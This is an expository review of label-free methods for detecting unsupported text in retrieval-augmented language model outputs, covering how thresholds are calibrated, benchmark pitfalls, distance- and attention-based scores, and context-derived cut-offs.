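# Detecting unsupported text from language models without labelled examples: thresholds set from the context

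## Unsupported text, labels and thresholds

A language model writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Everything it receives before it starts to write, including the question, is its context. Many applications also give it documents, such as search results, a report to summarise or a record of facts about a business. When a search step supplies the documents, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG reduces errors and gives readers something to check an answer against, but models still write unsupported text, meaning sentences that the documents do not back up. Much of the literature calls this "hallucination", a word that other authors use for any false statement a model makes.

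A detector of unsupported text reads the context and the output, and sometimes the model's internal numbers, and flags the parts of the output that may be unsupported. Many detectors learn to do this from labelled examples, which are outputs that a person or a judge model has marked as supported or unsupported. Labels cost money. To build the corpus described in *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields $25 an hour, assigned two of them to every output, and added a third review where the two differed considerably. Labels also describe the errors of particular models on particular tasks, and both the models and the tasks change. These problems have led to interest in detectors that use no labelled errors, especially those that use the context itself to set the threshold above which a score counts as too high.

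### Unsupported and false are different things

Suppose a passage describes the climate of Canberra, and the answer adds that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A detector of unsupported text should flag this addition even though it is true, because the fact is not in the passage. If the passage instead wrongly names Sydney as the capital and the answer repeats the mistake, the detector should pass that sentence, because the context fully supports it.

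This can seem backwards, but Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, defends it on the ground that a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages. Niu and colleagues took the same view in their annotation rules. Their annotators marked anything the reference text did not mention, even if it was probably true, because models often make mistakes when they supply details from memory. The annotators gave the probably true spans an extra tag, which appears on 1,928 of the corpus's 14,289 marked spans (13.5%). In question answering, the share is between 25% and 37% for each of the six models. A user who cares only about falsehood would therefore count a fair number of "correct" detections as false alarms.

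The two main kinds of unsupported text are contradictions, which conflict with the context, and baseless additions, which introduce something the context does not mention. In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) make the same division by sorting propositions into supported, contradicted and undetermined. Alansari and Luqman (2025) use the older terms "intrinsic" for contradictions and "extrinsic" for additions in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

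Two examples from Niu and colleagues show the difference between a contradiction and a baseless addition. In the contradiction, a news article reports that about 500 badly injured people had gone to Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road, but in a model's summary a team airlifts them. In the baseless addition, a restaurant's record lists takeout, but the model's description lists "takeout and delivery". Baseless additions are much more common in their corpus, especially in question answering. The two kinds may also need different detectors. The airlift sentence takes nearly all its content from the article and changes one detail, so a comparison of overall wording could easily miss it.

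### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score is a number attached to a token (a word or fragment of a word), a sentence or a whole answer, and a higher score means more suspect text. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags the text. Most of the scores in this field draw on a handful of quantities:

- Token probability is the probability that the model gave, just before writing a token, to the token it then wrote.
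- Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens: H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when a single token has all the probability.
- A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for one token.
- Attention is the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token while it processes the current one; every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.
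- An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or passage, such that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

The negative logarithm of the token probability can be used as a score. A token with probability 0.5 scores 0.69 and a token with probability 0.01 scores 4.6, so a threshold of 3 would flag only the second. But a token can be unlikely even when the text is supported. The first word of a sentence often is, because the sentence could have started in many ways. A threshold of 3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how supported text of the same sort usually scores, and labels are the obvious way to find out.

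### Four places where labels enter

The most visible use of labels is to train the score. Niu and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a whole language model, Llama-2-13B, to mark unsupported spans. A lighter method trains only a small network, called a probe, to recognise errors from the language model's hidden states.

A probe reads a particular layer, and choosing that layer by testing each one on labelled examples also uses labels. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that the best layer was always in the middle of the network, but that its exact position varied a good deal with the data set and the model. To choose a layer without labels, they estimate how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy at each layer and take the first lasting peak. This criterion is training-free, as they say, but the probe that reads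 the chosen layer is still trained on labelled answers.

With attention heads the same thing happens in reverse. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, describe their detector, TOHA, as training-free, and no part of its score comes from fitting a classifier. For each head it measures how loosely the tokens of the response connect to those of the prompt. But a model has hundreds of heads, and most are no use for the purpose. TOHA therefore takes two small annotated sets, one of unsupported and one of supported outputs, and ranks every head by the difference

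Δ = (mean score on unsupported examples) − (mean score on supported examples).

It averages the scores of the top heads, at most ten, and uses the same annotated examples to choose how many heads to include. This relies on labels much less than training a classifier does, but even this use is avoidable. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) describes a method that selects its heads without labels and uses a group of middle layers. The paper reports that picking the best single layer, which requires labels, brought only minor improvements.

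The threshold is a third place where labels can enter a detector, and it is easy to overlook. Bouke's detector compares the likelihood of a sentence with and without the context. It needs no training, and Bouke fixed in advance which direction counts as suspicious. Only the threshold comes from labelled development data, but the detector cannot flag anything without it. Alansari and Luqman warn that detectors based on model uncertainty are highly sensitive to how users calibrate the threshold.

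A method can also depend on labels without calling them labels. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) describe their setting as "zero-resource". Their method, which looks for wrong answers more generally, compares a new question's scores with those of a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. To build that set, they sample 20 answers to each question and compare them with a known right answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. They count a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of the 20 answers score 0.3 or above. No annotator marks the outputs, but someone must already have written the right answers.

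Labels enter a fourth time in testing, and here nobody can do without them, since an accuracy figure requires knowing which outputs were in fact unsupported. (Those labels can themselves come from word overlap or a judge model instead of people, as in the labelling schemes that *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares.) "Training-free" often rules out only the use of labels to train the score:

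| Detector | Training the score | Choosing layers or heads | Choosing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | labels | no labels | none needed for the reported measure |
| Bazarova and colleagues | no labels | labels | none needed for the reported measure |
| Bouke, basic version | no labels | does not apply | labels |
| Li and colleagues | no labels | does not apply | known right answers |

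A context-calibrated threshold is one that the detector computes for each case from statistics of that case's own context, without labelled hallucinations. It is an attempt to remove labels from the last column. The term is descriptive, as the idea has no established name. A context full of rare names and figures might get a different cut-off from one in plain prose. The rules for computing the threshold vary.

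Such a rule can still contain a number that came from labels. *Ask a Local* (2025) describes a similar rule, which flags words whose score is more than a certain number of standard deviations above the mean for the same answer. The mean and standard deviation come from the answer itself, but *Ask a Local* tuned the number of standard deviations on a validation set.

### Measuring a detector

Once a threshold is in place, a detector can go wrong in two ways. Its false-alarm rate is the share of supported items that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of unsupported items that it fails to flag. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Prevalence is a property of the data: the share of all items that are unsupported. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsupported, depends on all of these. With prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate a,

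precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random unsupported item scores higher than a random supported one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its main measure. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores because it involves no threshold, but for the same reason a high AUROC does not show that anyone could find a good threshold.

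### RAGTruth

RAGTruth, a corpus by Niu and colleagues, is the data set used most often in this work. It has 2,965 inputs from three tasks. In 989 of them, a model answers an everyday question from three retrieved passages. In 1,033, it writes an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from structured data and up to three customer reviews (data-to-text writing). In the remaining 943, it summarises a news article. Six models answered every input: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Mistral-7B, and three sizes of Llama 2. The errors in RAGTruth are ones these models actually made, but the models all date from 2023 and are far behind current systems.

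That makes 17,790 outputs, of which 43.1% contain at least one unsupported span. The share is 68.6% in data-to-text writing and roughly 30% in the other two tasks. Models often read a blank field as "no", and the annotators' decision to mark this as unsupported explains part of the excess. These cases make up about 17.7% of the marked spans in data-to-text writing. The two annotators agreed more often on whether an output contained an error (91.8% of outputs) than on where the error began and ended (78.8% of spans).

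Niu and colleagues set aside 150 inputs from each task for testing, which with six models gives 2,700 outputs. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, counts 943 of these with an unsupported span. (The corpus also has 943 news inputs, by coincidence.) The outputs contain about 341,000 tokens, of which 4.16% are unsupported. Prevalence in the same test set is therefore about 35% by output but about 4% by token. The unsupported tokens also come in runs, with a mean length of around 11 in Itkin's model of the data.

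### What a 10% false-alarm rate means

The test set has 341,000 tokens, of which about 14,200 are unsupported. A detector that catches 80% of unsupported tokens and flags 10% of supported ones would catch about 11,350 unsupported tokens, but it would also flag about 32,700 of the 326,800 supported ones. Its precision would be about 26%, so roughly three flags in four would be wrong. To reach 50% precision without losing any detections, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 3.5%.

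The AUROC doesn't show any of this. A yes-or-no detector with these two error rates has an AUROC of 0.85, which would look respectable in most results tables. If half of all tokens were unsupported, its precision would be 89%, but its AUROC would still be 0.85, because AUROC compares one unsupported item with one supported item, regardless of how many there are of each. Prevalence varies this much in practice. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in RAGTruth's question-answering outputs, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contain unsupported text, compared with 51.2% of those from the smallest Llama 2 model.

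Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, showed that ROC curves can mislead readers when one class is much rarer than the other, and recommended plotting precision against recall. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the first token of each unsupported span, where prevalence is 2.4%. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.900 but a precision-recall area of only 0.330. A second detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.895, but a higher precision-recall area, 0.362, so which one looks better depends on the measure. Guessing would give a precision-recall area of 0.024, so both detectors had found a real signal.

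Precision also needs a baseline, because a detector that flags every output has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to judge the data-to-text outputs, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. About two thirds of the outputs in that task contain an error, so this is hardly better than flagging every one. On news summaries, the same judge had a recall of 97.6% and a precision of 31.5%.

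It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is measured per token or per answer. At 10% per token, a fully supported answer of 120 tokens would have about 12 flagged tokens on average. Itkin notes that to raise a false alarm on only 1% of such answers, a detector would need a rate of about one token in 10,000. Even at the much higher rate of one false alarm per 100 supported tokens, the trained detectors that Itkin compared raised an alarm at or after the start of the first unsupported span in only 21% to 40% of the outputs that contained such a span.

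## The view that a response should resemble its context

Supported text gets its content from the context. A faithful summary repeats or rephrases its source, and a good answer about a lease contains the names, dates and sums in the lease. Unsupported text contains content from elsewhere, often from the model's memory. A representation that places texts with similar content close together should therefore place supported text near the context and unsupported text farther away. The distance could then serve as a score that requires no labelled errors to compute.

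One advantage of this view is that each context supplies its own point of comparison, so the same procedure applies to a medical record and a restaurant listing. The view also suits baseless additions, the more common kind of error in RAGTruth. The idea extends to the inside of the model. A model that answers from a passage has to draw on it through attention, which should leave a trace in the attention weights and hidden states even when the wording of the answer is unremarkable.

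Researchers have looked for this closeness in hidden states, attention weights and sentence embeddings. Their results differ on whether unsupported text lies farther from the context or closer to it.

### Distances between hidden states

*Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025) compares the hidden states of the prompt (the retrieved text and the question) with those of the response. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the average prompt to Llama-2-7B has 446 tokens and the average response 267. Each token has its own vector, so the method typically compares two sets of several hundred vectors.

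To measure the gap between the clouds they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. It requires a kernel k(x, y), a function that is larger when two vectors are more alike. For prompt vectors x₁, …, xₘ and response vectors y₁, …, yₙ, the estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

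The first two terms are the average similarity within the prompt and within the response, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. Oblovatny and colleagues use the kernel k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖ₚ^q, a negative distance, and chose p and q by grid search. With this kernel, MMD² is twice the average distance between the prompt and the response, minus the average distance within each.

Suppose each token were represented by a single number instead of a vector, and the prompt's two tokens were at 0 and 1. With p and q both 1, a response with tokens at 4 and 5 has an average distance of 4 from the prompt. The two tokens within each text are 1 apart, so the estimate is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. A response with tokens at 1 and 2 has an average distance of 1 from the prompt, so the estimate is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

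The vectors come from individual attention heads. (Each head produces its own vector for every token, and a layer combines them.) The final score is the average over N selected heads, with the sign reversed:

score = −(1/N) Σ MMD² between prompt and response in each head.

The minus sign conflicts with the view described in this section. Oblovatny and colleagues had expected unsupported responses to lie farther from the prompt, but found that they tended to lie closer. Unsupported responses also reused the context's wording about as much as supported ones did, measured by the share of each response that belonged to its longest common subsequence with the context.

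Their explanation is "lazy" generation. A correct answer often requires the model to transform its input, which moves the hidden states away from the prompt, while an unsupported answer may come from shallow rephrasing. This is a conjecture, since none of their experiments measured how much work a response took. It still points to a weakness in the original view, which is that good answers don't always copy their context.

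The table gives the AUROC of this score on three models. The first figure in each cell is for the fixed kernel above, and the second is for a trained kernel, which passes the vectors through a small network before comparing them. CoQA and SQuAD are reading-comprehension datasets.

| Model | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.741 / 0.770 | 0.675 / 0.707 | 0.886 / 0.898 | 0.979 / 0.988 |
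| Mistral-7B | 0.772 / 0.865 | 0.641 / 0.664 | 0.926 / 0.955 | 0.966 / 0.968 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.768 / 0.797 | 0.600 / 0.657 | 0.899 / 0.925 | 0.944 / 0.953 |

The score does much better on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers average 9 to 34 tokens and GPT-4o supplied the labels. On RAGTruth, where responses average 142 to 267 tokens and people supplied the labels, the fixed kernel never exceeds 0.772. RAGTruth's responses are closer to what a RAG system produces.

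The choice of distance matters less. With Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth questions, the average Euclidean distance between prompt and response tokens gave 0.718, and Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far one set of tokens must move to match the other, gave 0.752. The exception was the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the single most isolated point and gave 0.517.

Training the kernel requires labelled examples and raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.093. The fixed kernel also relies on labels, because they are used to choose its heads. Oblovatny and colleagues ranked the heads by their AUROC on labelled training data, then used a labelled validation set to decide how many to keep, up to six. The choice of heads matters a good deal, since applying the same procedure to whole layers lowered the AUROC on CoQA from 0.886 to 0.614 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.926 to 0.578 for Mistral-7B. So it isn't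 quite fair to compare the fixed kernel with SelfCheckGPT, which needs no labels. SelfCheckGPT samples further answers and checks whether they agree, and it scored between 0.646 and 0.709 on RAGTruth questions.

The ranking favours heads in which unsupported responses lie closer to the prompt, and Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads to choose from. The test results show that this surprising pattern is real in the chosen heads, but not that it holds across the model as a whole.

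A later version of the work needs no labelled hallucinations. It fits the method on natural language inference (NLI) data, where the labels record whether one sentence follows from another, and then applies it to hallucination detection. Oblovatny and colleagues call this "fully unsupervised", although people still had to label the NLI data.

### Attention graphs

TOHA, the detector that Bazarova and colleagues built from attention heads, follows the expected pattern, scoring a response as more suspect the farther it is from its prompt. It measures this separation with MTop-Div, which comes from topology but can be explained with a small graph.

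For one attention head, each token of the prompt and response is a point. The distance between two points is one minus the attention weight between them, so a higher weight puts tokens closer together. MTop-Div finds the links with the smallest total length that connect every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens, and computes that total. Prompt tokens count as already connected, so links among them add no length. The chosen links form a minimal spanning forest.

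Take a prompt with tokens P1 and P2 and a response with tokens R1 and R2. R1 puts an attention weight of 0.7 on P1 and 0.1 on P2, and the rest on itself. R2 puts 0.2 on P1, 0.1 on P2 and 0.6 on R1. The relevant distances are:

- R1 to P1: 1 − 0.7 = 0.3
- R1 to P2: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- R2 to P1: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- R2 to P2: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- R2 to R1: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

The shortest way to attach both response tokens is to link R1 to P1 and R2 to R1, for a total length of 0.7, or 0.35 per response token. R2 attends only weakly to the prompt, but it is linked to R1, which attends to the prompt more strongly. If R1 instead put only 0.2 of its attention on P1, the link from R1 to the prompt would have length 0.8 and the total would rise to 1.2, or 0.6 per response token, even though R2 had not changed.

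The forest has exactly one link for each response token, and no link is longer than 1. The total length therefore lies between zero and the number of response tokens, and the average length lies between zero and one. Averaging makes long and short responses easier to compare, but it doesn't supply a cut-off, because the usual level of attention differs between attention heads.

Across five language models, Bazarova and colleagues found that divergence was higher for unsupported responses in certain heads, which they pick using annotated examples. They also tried a variant that uses heads specialised in copying from earlier text, which can be identified without labelled hallucinations. This variant is closer to the original idea because supported text should involve copying.

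*CodeTD* (2026) applies the same divergence to code. It measures how well a generated program connects to its specification, and treats weak attention between the two as a sign that the model has drifted from the prompt. It counts loops in the graph as well as separate pieces and trains a classifier on these features, so it too needs labels.

Bazarova worked on both TOHA, which uses attention, and the hidden-state method of Oblovatny and colleagues. Unsupported text is farther from the prompt in the heads TOHA chooses, but closer in those the hidden-state method chooses. These results are compatible because attention weights record where a head attends, while its output vectors record what it computes. Each method's ranking also favours heads that show its own direction. Both methods need labelled examples to make the distance usable. Without labels, someone would have to guess which heads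 to trust and which direction to expect in them.

TOHA's graph also doesn't separate the evidence from the rest of the prompt, which includes the question and any instructions. A response token that attends strongly to the question therefore counts as well connected even if it attends little to the retrieved passage.

### Angles between question, context and answer

The Semantic Grounding Index keeps the question and the context apart. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, defined it for sentence embeddings, which come from a separate encoder, so it works even when the language model's internals are out of reach. Write θ(a, b) for the angle between the embeddings of two texts. For a question q, a context c and a response r,

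SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c).

A value above 1 means that the response is closer to the context than to the question. The idea is that when a model fails to use its passages, its response stays close to the question, repeating the question's terms without adding anything from the passages. Marin calls this "semantic laziness".

Angles obey the triangle inequality: the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Going from the response to the question by way of the context gives

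θ(r, q) ≤ θ(r, c) + θ(q, c),

and going from the response to the context by way of the question gives

θ(r, c) ≤ θ(r, q) + θ(q, c), so θ(r, q) ≥ θ(r, c) − θ(q, c).

Dividing both by θ(r, c) confines the index to

1 − θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) ≤ SGI ≤ 1 + θ(q, c)/θ(r, c).

(When the question is farther from the context than the response is, the lower limit becomes θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) − 1.)

If the question and context are 10° apart and the response is 50° from the context, the index must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, however good or bad the response is. If the question and context are instead 80° apart, the range widens to between 0.6 and 2.6. A cut-off of 0.75 could therefore flag the response in the second context but never in the first. A value of 0.85 is near the minimum in the first context and less extreme in the second. The same value means different things in different contexts, which is an argument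 for a threshold that takes the context into account.

Marin predicted from these limits that the index would work better when question and context are far apart, and tested this on 5,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs right answers to questions with false ones written by ChatGPT. The AUROC was 0.721 in the third of items with the smallest angle between question and context, 0.768 in the middle third, and 0.832 in the third with the largest angle. This is a problem for RAG, because many retrieval systems select the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and those are the contexts in which the index can vary least.

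Over all 5,000 items, supported answers had an average index of 1.19 and unsupported answers 0.91. Across five encoders, Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, ranged from 0.92 to 1.28, and the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.824. The encoders' scores also correlated closely, at 0.85 on average. Marin takes this as evidence that the index measures something in the text and not a quirk of one encoder. That seems right, but the index could still be measuring a quirk of the benchmark, since all five encoders scored the same answers.

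Marin also measured the two angles separately. Cohen's d was 1.39 to 1.62 for the angle between response and question, higher than for the full index with every encoder, but only 0.38 to 0.45 for the angle between response and context. Dividing by the context angle therefore made the separation worse. If the positive sign means the same thing for both angles, supported answers were also slightly farther from the context than unsupported ones. On HaluEval, the index mostly measures how much an answer resembles its question.

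Marín's later paper, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), supports this. It reports a mean AUROC of 0.805 for the index on HaluEval, compared with 0.941 for the cosine similarity between question and answer, which ignores the context. The index figures for three of the encoders match the 2025 figures to three decimal places, although the stated sample is twice as large, so they add little independent confirmation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a control using only the answer texts reaches 0.98 on the same benchmark.

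Marín's two papers also report opposite results about which answers lie closer to the question. In the 2025 paper, HaluEval's false answers are closer than the right ones. In the 2026 paper, the right answer is closer in 88% to 97% of 500 pairs, depending on the encoder, and two of the encoders were also used in the 2025 paper. Both results can hardly be true of the same benchmark. Someone with labels could check the direction and reverse the score if necessary, but a label-free detector needs the right direction in advance.

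Marin's test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, gave an AUROC of 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark has no retrieved passages, so the test used only the question angle. It shows that an answer's closeness to its question is a poor indicator of truth, but it doesn't show how well the full index would find answers that a passage doesn't support.

The index is also a ratio of two distances, so it ignores their size. A response 85° from the question and 80° from the context is nearly unrelated to both, but its index is 1.06, and a value above 1 is meant to indicate support. Marín accepts that the index cannot detect answers that drift away from both the question and the context. Even high values did not guarantee support on HaluEval, where about 65% of the answers in the highest-scoring tenth were unsupported.

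### A test on four data sets

Sinha (2025) tested the resemblance view more directly in *The Semantic Illusion*, with three scores that compare a response with its documents without using the question.

- Retrieval-attribution divergence is one minus the cosine similarity between the response and the most similar document.
- Semantic entailment calibration uses an NLI model. For each sentence of the response it takes the highest probability that any document entails it, and the score is one minus the lowest of these values, so a single unsupported sentence can raise it.
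- Token-level factual grounding is the share of the response's content words that have no sufficiently similar word in the documents.

The detector averages the three with equal weights. Sinha then sets the threshold from labelled hallucinations. For Natural Questions, Sinha sorts the scores of the 595 unsupported answers in the calibration set and takes the 30th lowest as the threshold, so about 95% of them score at or above it. If new unsupported answers are statistically like those in the calibration set, the detector should flag at least 95% of them on average. This method, a form of conformal prediction, controls the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate, which is the result of interest.

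| Data set | Source of the unsupported text | Unsupported text flagged | Supported text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | false answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | ordinary errors by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's errors in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they come from somewhere else. On HaluEval, the same detector flagged every supported answer and did slightly worse than flagging answers at random. The demanding target doesn't fully explain this, because when Sinha lowered it to 80%, the detector still flagged 80.6% of unsupported answers and 90.2% of supported ones. In that range of scores, the answers that most resembled their documents were more often unsupported.

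This fits Marin's results better than it first appears to, because Marin's high scores on HaluEval came mainly from the angle to the question and little from the angle to the context. Sinha's scores use only the documents and provide almost no signal there.

ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval answers on instruction, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. Marín argues that text written under such an instruction carries traces of it. RAGTruth is the better test, and the detector did only a little better on it than random flagging. The false-alarm rate was measured on 65 supported examples and has a 95% confidence interval from 77.2% to 94.5%. The rate was similar for question answering (85%), summaries (90%) and data-to-text writing (87%), and it varied little between model families.

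The WikiBio figure is less reliable because 92% of the set's 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves about 19 supported ones. Sinha also writes that the score's direction is reversed on WikiBio compared with HaluEval, but the reported means don't support this. Unsupported text scored higher on both sets, by a wider margin on WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) than on HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302).

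Stronger components of the same kind didn't make the detector work on HaluEval. At a target of 95%, a large embedding model from OpenAI flagged 100% of supported answers, and a cross-encoder, which reads document and response together, flagged 99%. Each of Sinha's own scores did about the same, with the token-level score alone flagging 98%. A combination of two NLI models did clearly better, flagging 57% of supported answers while still catching 93.2% of unsupported ones. Entailment is a stricter relation than similarity, so this result favours checking whether an answer follows from a passage over measuring how close it is to the passage.

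Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whether each answer was faithful to its document. It flagged 7% of supported answers (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%) and 67% of unsupported ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding detector, with a threshold set to catch 67% of unsupported answers, would flag about 78% of supported ones. The judge model received a short instruction and no labelled examples, so it is also label-free in this report's sense. It missed a third of the errors, and judges' performance varies by task. GPT-4-turbo, for example, tended to flag nearly everything in RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs. But GPT-4o-mini's results show that the text contains the information needed to catch many of these errors.

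### Small errors and sound inferences

Both kinds of mistake follow from what the representations record. Marín gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities, occur in similar sentences, and fit the grammar of the answer. Sentence encoders are trained to give similar representations to texts that are paired in their training data. These pairs reflect shared topics and wording much more than truth, so the two answers get nearly the same representation.

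This problem is worse in longer sentences. As a rough model, suppose a sentence's embedding is the average of its token vectors. Changing one token in a sentence of 20 then moves the average by one twentieth of the difference between the old and new vectors. The airlift in the Kathmandu summary involved changing only a few words. Changing "did" to "did not" reverses a claim by adding a single common word.

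Suppose a report gives a company's sales for three years as 40, 35 and 28 million dollars. "Sales were 40, 35 and 82 million dollars" is unsupported, but it is almost a copy of the report. "The business shrank by nearly a third" follows from the figures (the fall is 30%) but shares almost no words with them. A detector that scores sentences by their distance from the report would rate the second sentence as more suspect. The same problem arises with a summary that replaces a page of incidents with one general statement, or an answer that combines a start date and a duration to give an end date. Users often want answers like these, because they could have found a copied sentence themselves.

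Marín tested closeness on false answers written by a person rather than by a language model prompted to produce them. The person, who had no expert knowledge, answered 212 questions from memory, and the paper compares these answers with correct ones of similar length. The average cosine similarity between a false answer and its correct counterpart was between 0.72 and 0.92, depending on the encoder, compared with between 0.10 and 0.78 for HaluEval. The exact figures may not generalise because all 212 answers came from one person, but errors like these would be hard to detect by distance.

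Detection rates also depended on the kind of error. In subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, the rate was 56.9%, compared with 50% by chance. A false account of what a database command does can use all the same technical terms as the true one. The rate was 87.8% in subjects where the false answers borrowed from a neighbouring topic. For instance, an explanation of gene editing that describes the repair of misfolded proteins uses terms that do not appear in the correct explanation.

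### What defenders can reply

That last result gives the view some support, because distance does respond to unsupported text that brings in foreign content, as the larger baseless additions do. Defenders can leave contradictions to an NLI model or a judge and still claim to catch the rest. But many additions are small or stay on topic, such as the "delivery" that a model added to a restaurant's "takeout". Sinha's results on RAGTruth, which contains additions of every size, suggest that too few additions are easy to detect for a detector based on embeddings to work well overall.

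Defenders can also object to the target of catching 95% of unsupported text. If the scores of supported and unsupported text both follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has to flag about 76% of supported text to meet that target. Even an AUROC of 0.95 would mean a false-alarm rate of about 25%. A detector can therefore have a very high false-alarm rate at that target and still rank answers usefully, which might satisfy someone who only wants to send the worst tenth of answers for review. This objection is fair for RAGTruth but doesn't help much on HaluEval, where Sinha's means and standard deviations would give an AUROC of only about 0.56 on the same assumptions.

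A better reply is that Sinha tested neither MMD nor TOHA. The study included an attention score, which flagged every supported answer on HaluEval, but that score only approximates another published method. Hidden states and attention come from the model that wrote the response, so they could reflect whether it used the passage, information an outside encoder has no access to. The best evidence for this is the fixed-kernel results of 0.741 to 0.772 on RAGTruth questions, though they depend on heads chosen with labels and on a direction opposite to the one expected under this view. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 other methods, most of them based on internal states, and none scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth.

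Low cost is a weaker reason to use embeddings than it used to be. Sinha suggests screening answers with them so that a judge model examines only the suspicious ones. But a screen that flags 88% of supported answers saves little money, and the 200 judgments by GPT-4o-mini cost about two cents in total.

Defenders of this view could replace the fixed cut-off with one based on the spread of distances inside each context. This might remove some false alarms, because the limits on the Semantic Grounding Index show that the same value can be extreme in one context and ordinary in another. It could help when a context's sentences are all unlike one another, since even a faithful answer will be far from most of them. It couldn't separate "28 million" from "82 million", because any cut-off loose enough to pass the correct figure would almost certainly pass the wrong one too.

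## Setting the threshold from the context's own scores

Every sentence in the context is supported because it is part of the context. Without any labels, a detector can therefore score these sentences to measure how supported text usually scores for that context. It then flags any response sentence whose score would be unusual for a context sentence.

This works with most of the distances described in the previous section. The easiest to follow is the distance to the nearest context sentence. A context sentence is at distance zero from itself, so the detector leaves it out and compares it with the rest:

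dᵢ = the smallest distance from context sentence i to any other context sentence,

d(r) = the smallest distance from response sentence r to any context sentence.

Suppose a context has three sentences, A, B and C. A and B are 0.25 apart, A and C are 0.35 apart, and B and C are 0.40 apart. A and B each score 0.25, and C scores 0.35. A response sentence that scores 0.30 looks ordinary here, but one that scores 0.60 doesn't.

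The detector still needs a rule for how unusual a response sentence must be before it is flagged. It can set the cut-off a number of standard deviations above the context's mean score, rank the sentence among the context sentences, or compare it with text known to be unrelated. The first two rules are meant to limit false alarms, and the third a particular kind of miss. None of them limits the miss rate in general, because that depends on how unsupported text scores, which can't be determined from the context.

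### Mean plus k standard deviations

If the context scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the threshold is

T = m + ks,

where k is a number chosen in advance. With a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.06 and k = 2, the threshold is 0.42, so the detector flags a response sentence at 0.45.

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits the rate of false alarms. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance that a value lies at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). This limit is 20% at k = 2 and 10% at k = 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the actual chances are 2.3% and 0.13%.

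The gap is large because the inequality has to cover the worst case. At k = 2, the worst case is a distribution with 20% of its values exactly two standard deviations above the mean and the other 80% half a standard deviation below it. A context's scores could look a little like this if 80% of its sentences were about one subject and the rest about something else.

The table shows the k that each assumption requires for a given false-alarm rate. The last column is for the rank rule, which the next subsection explains.

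| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | k, for any distribution | k, for a normal distribution | Context sentences the rank rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.28 | 9 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 | 19 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 | 99 |

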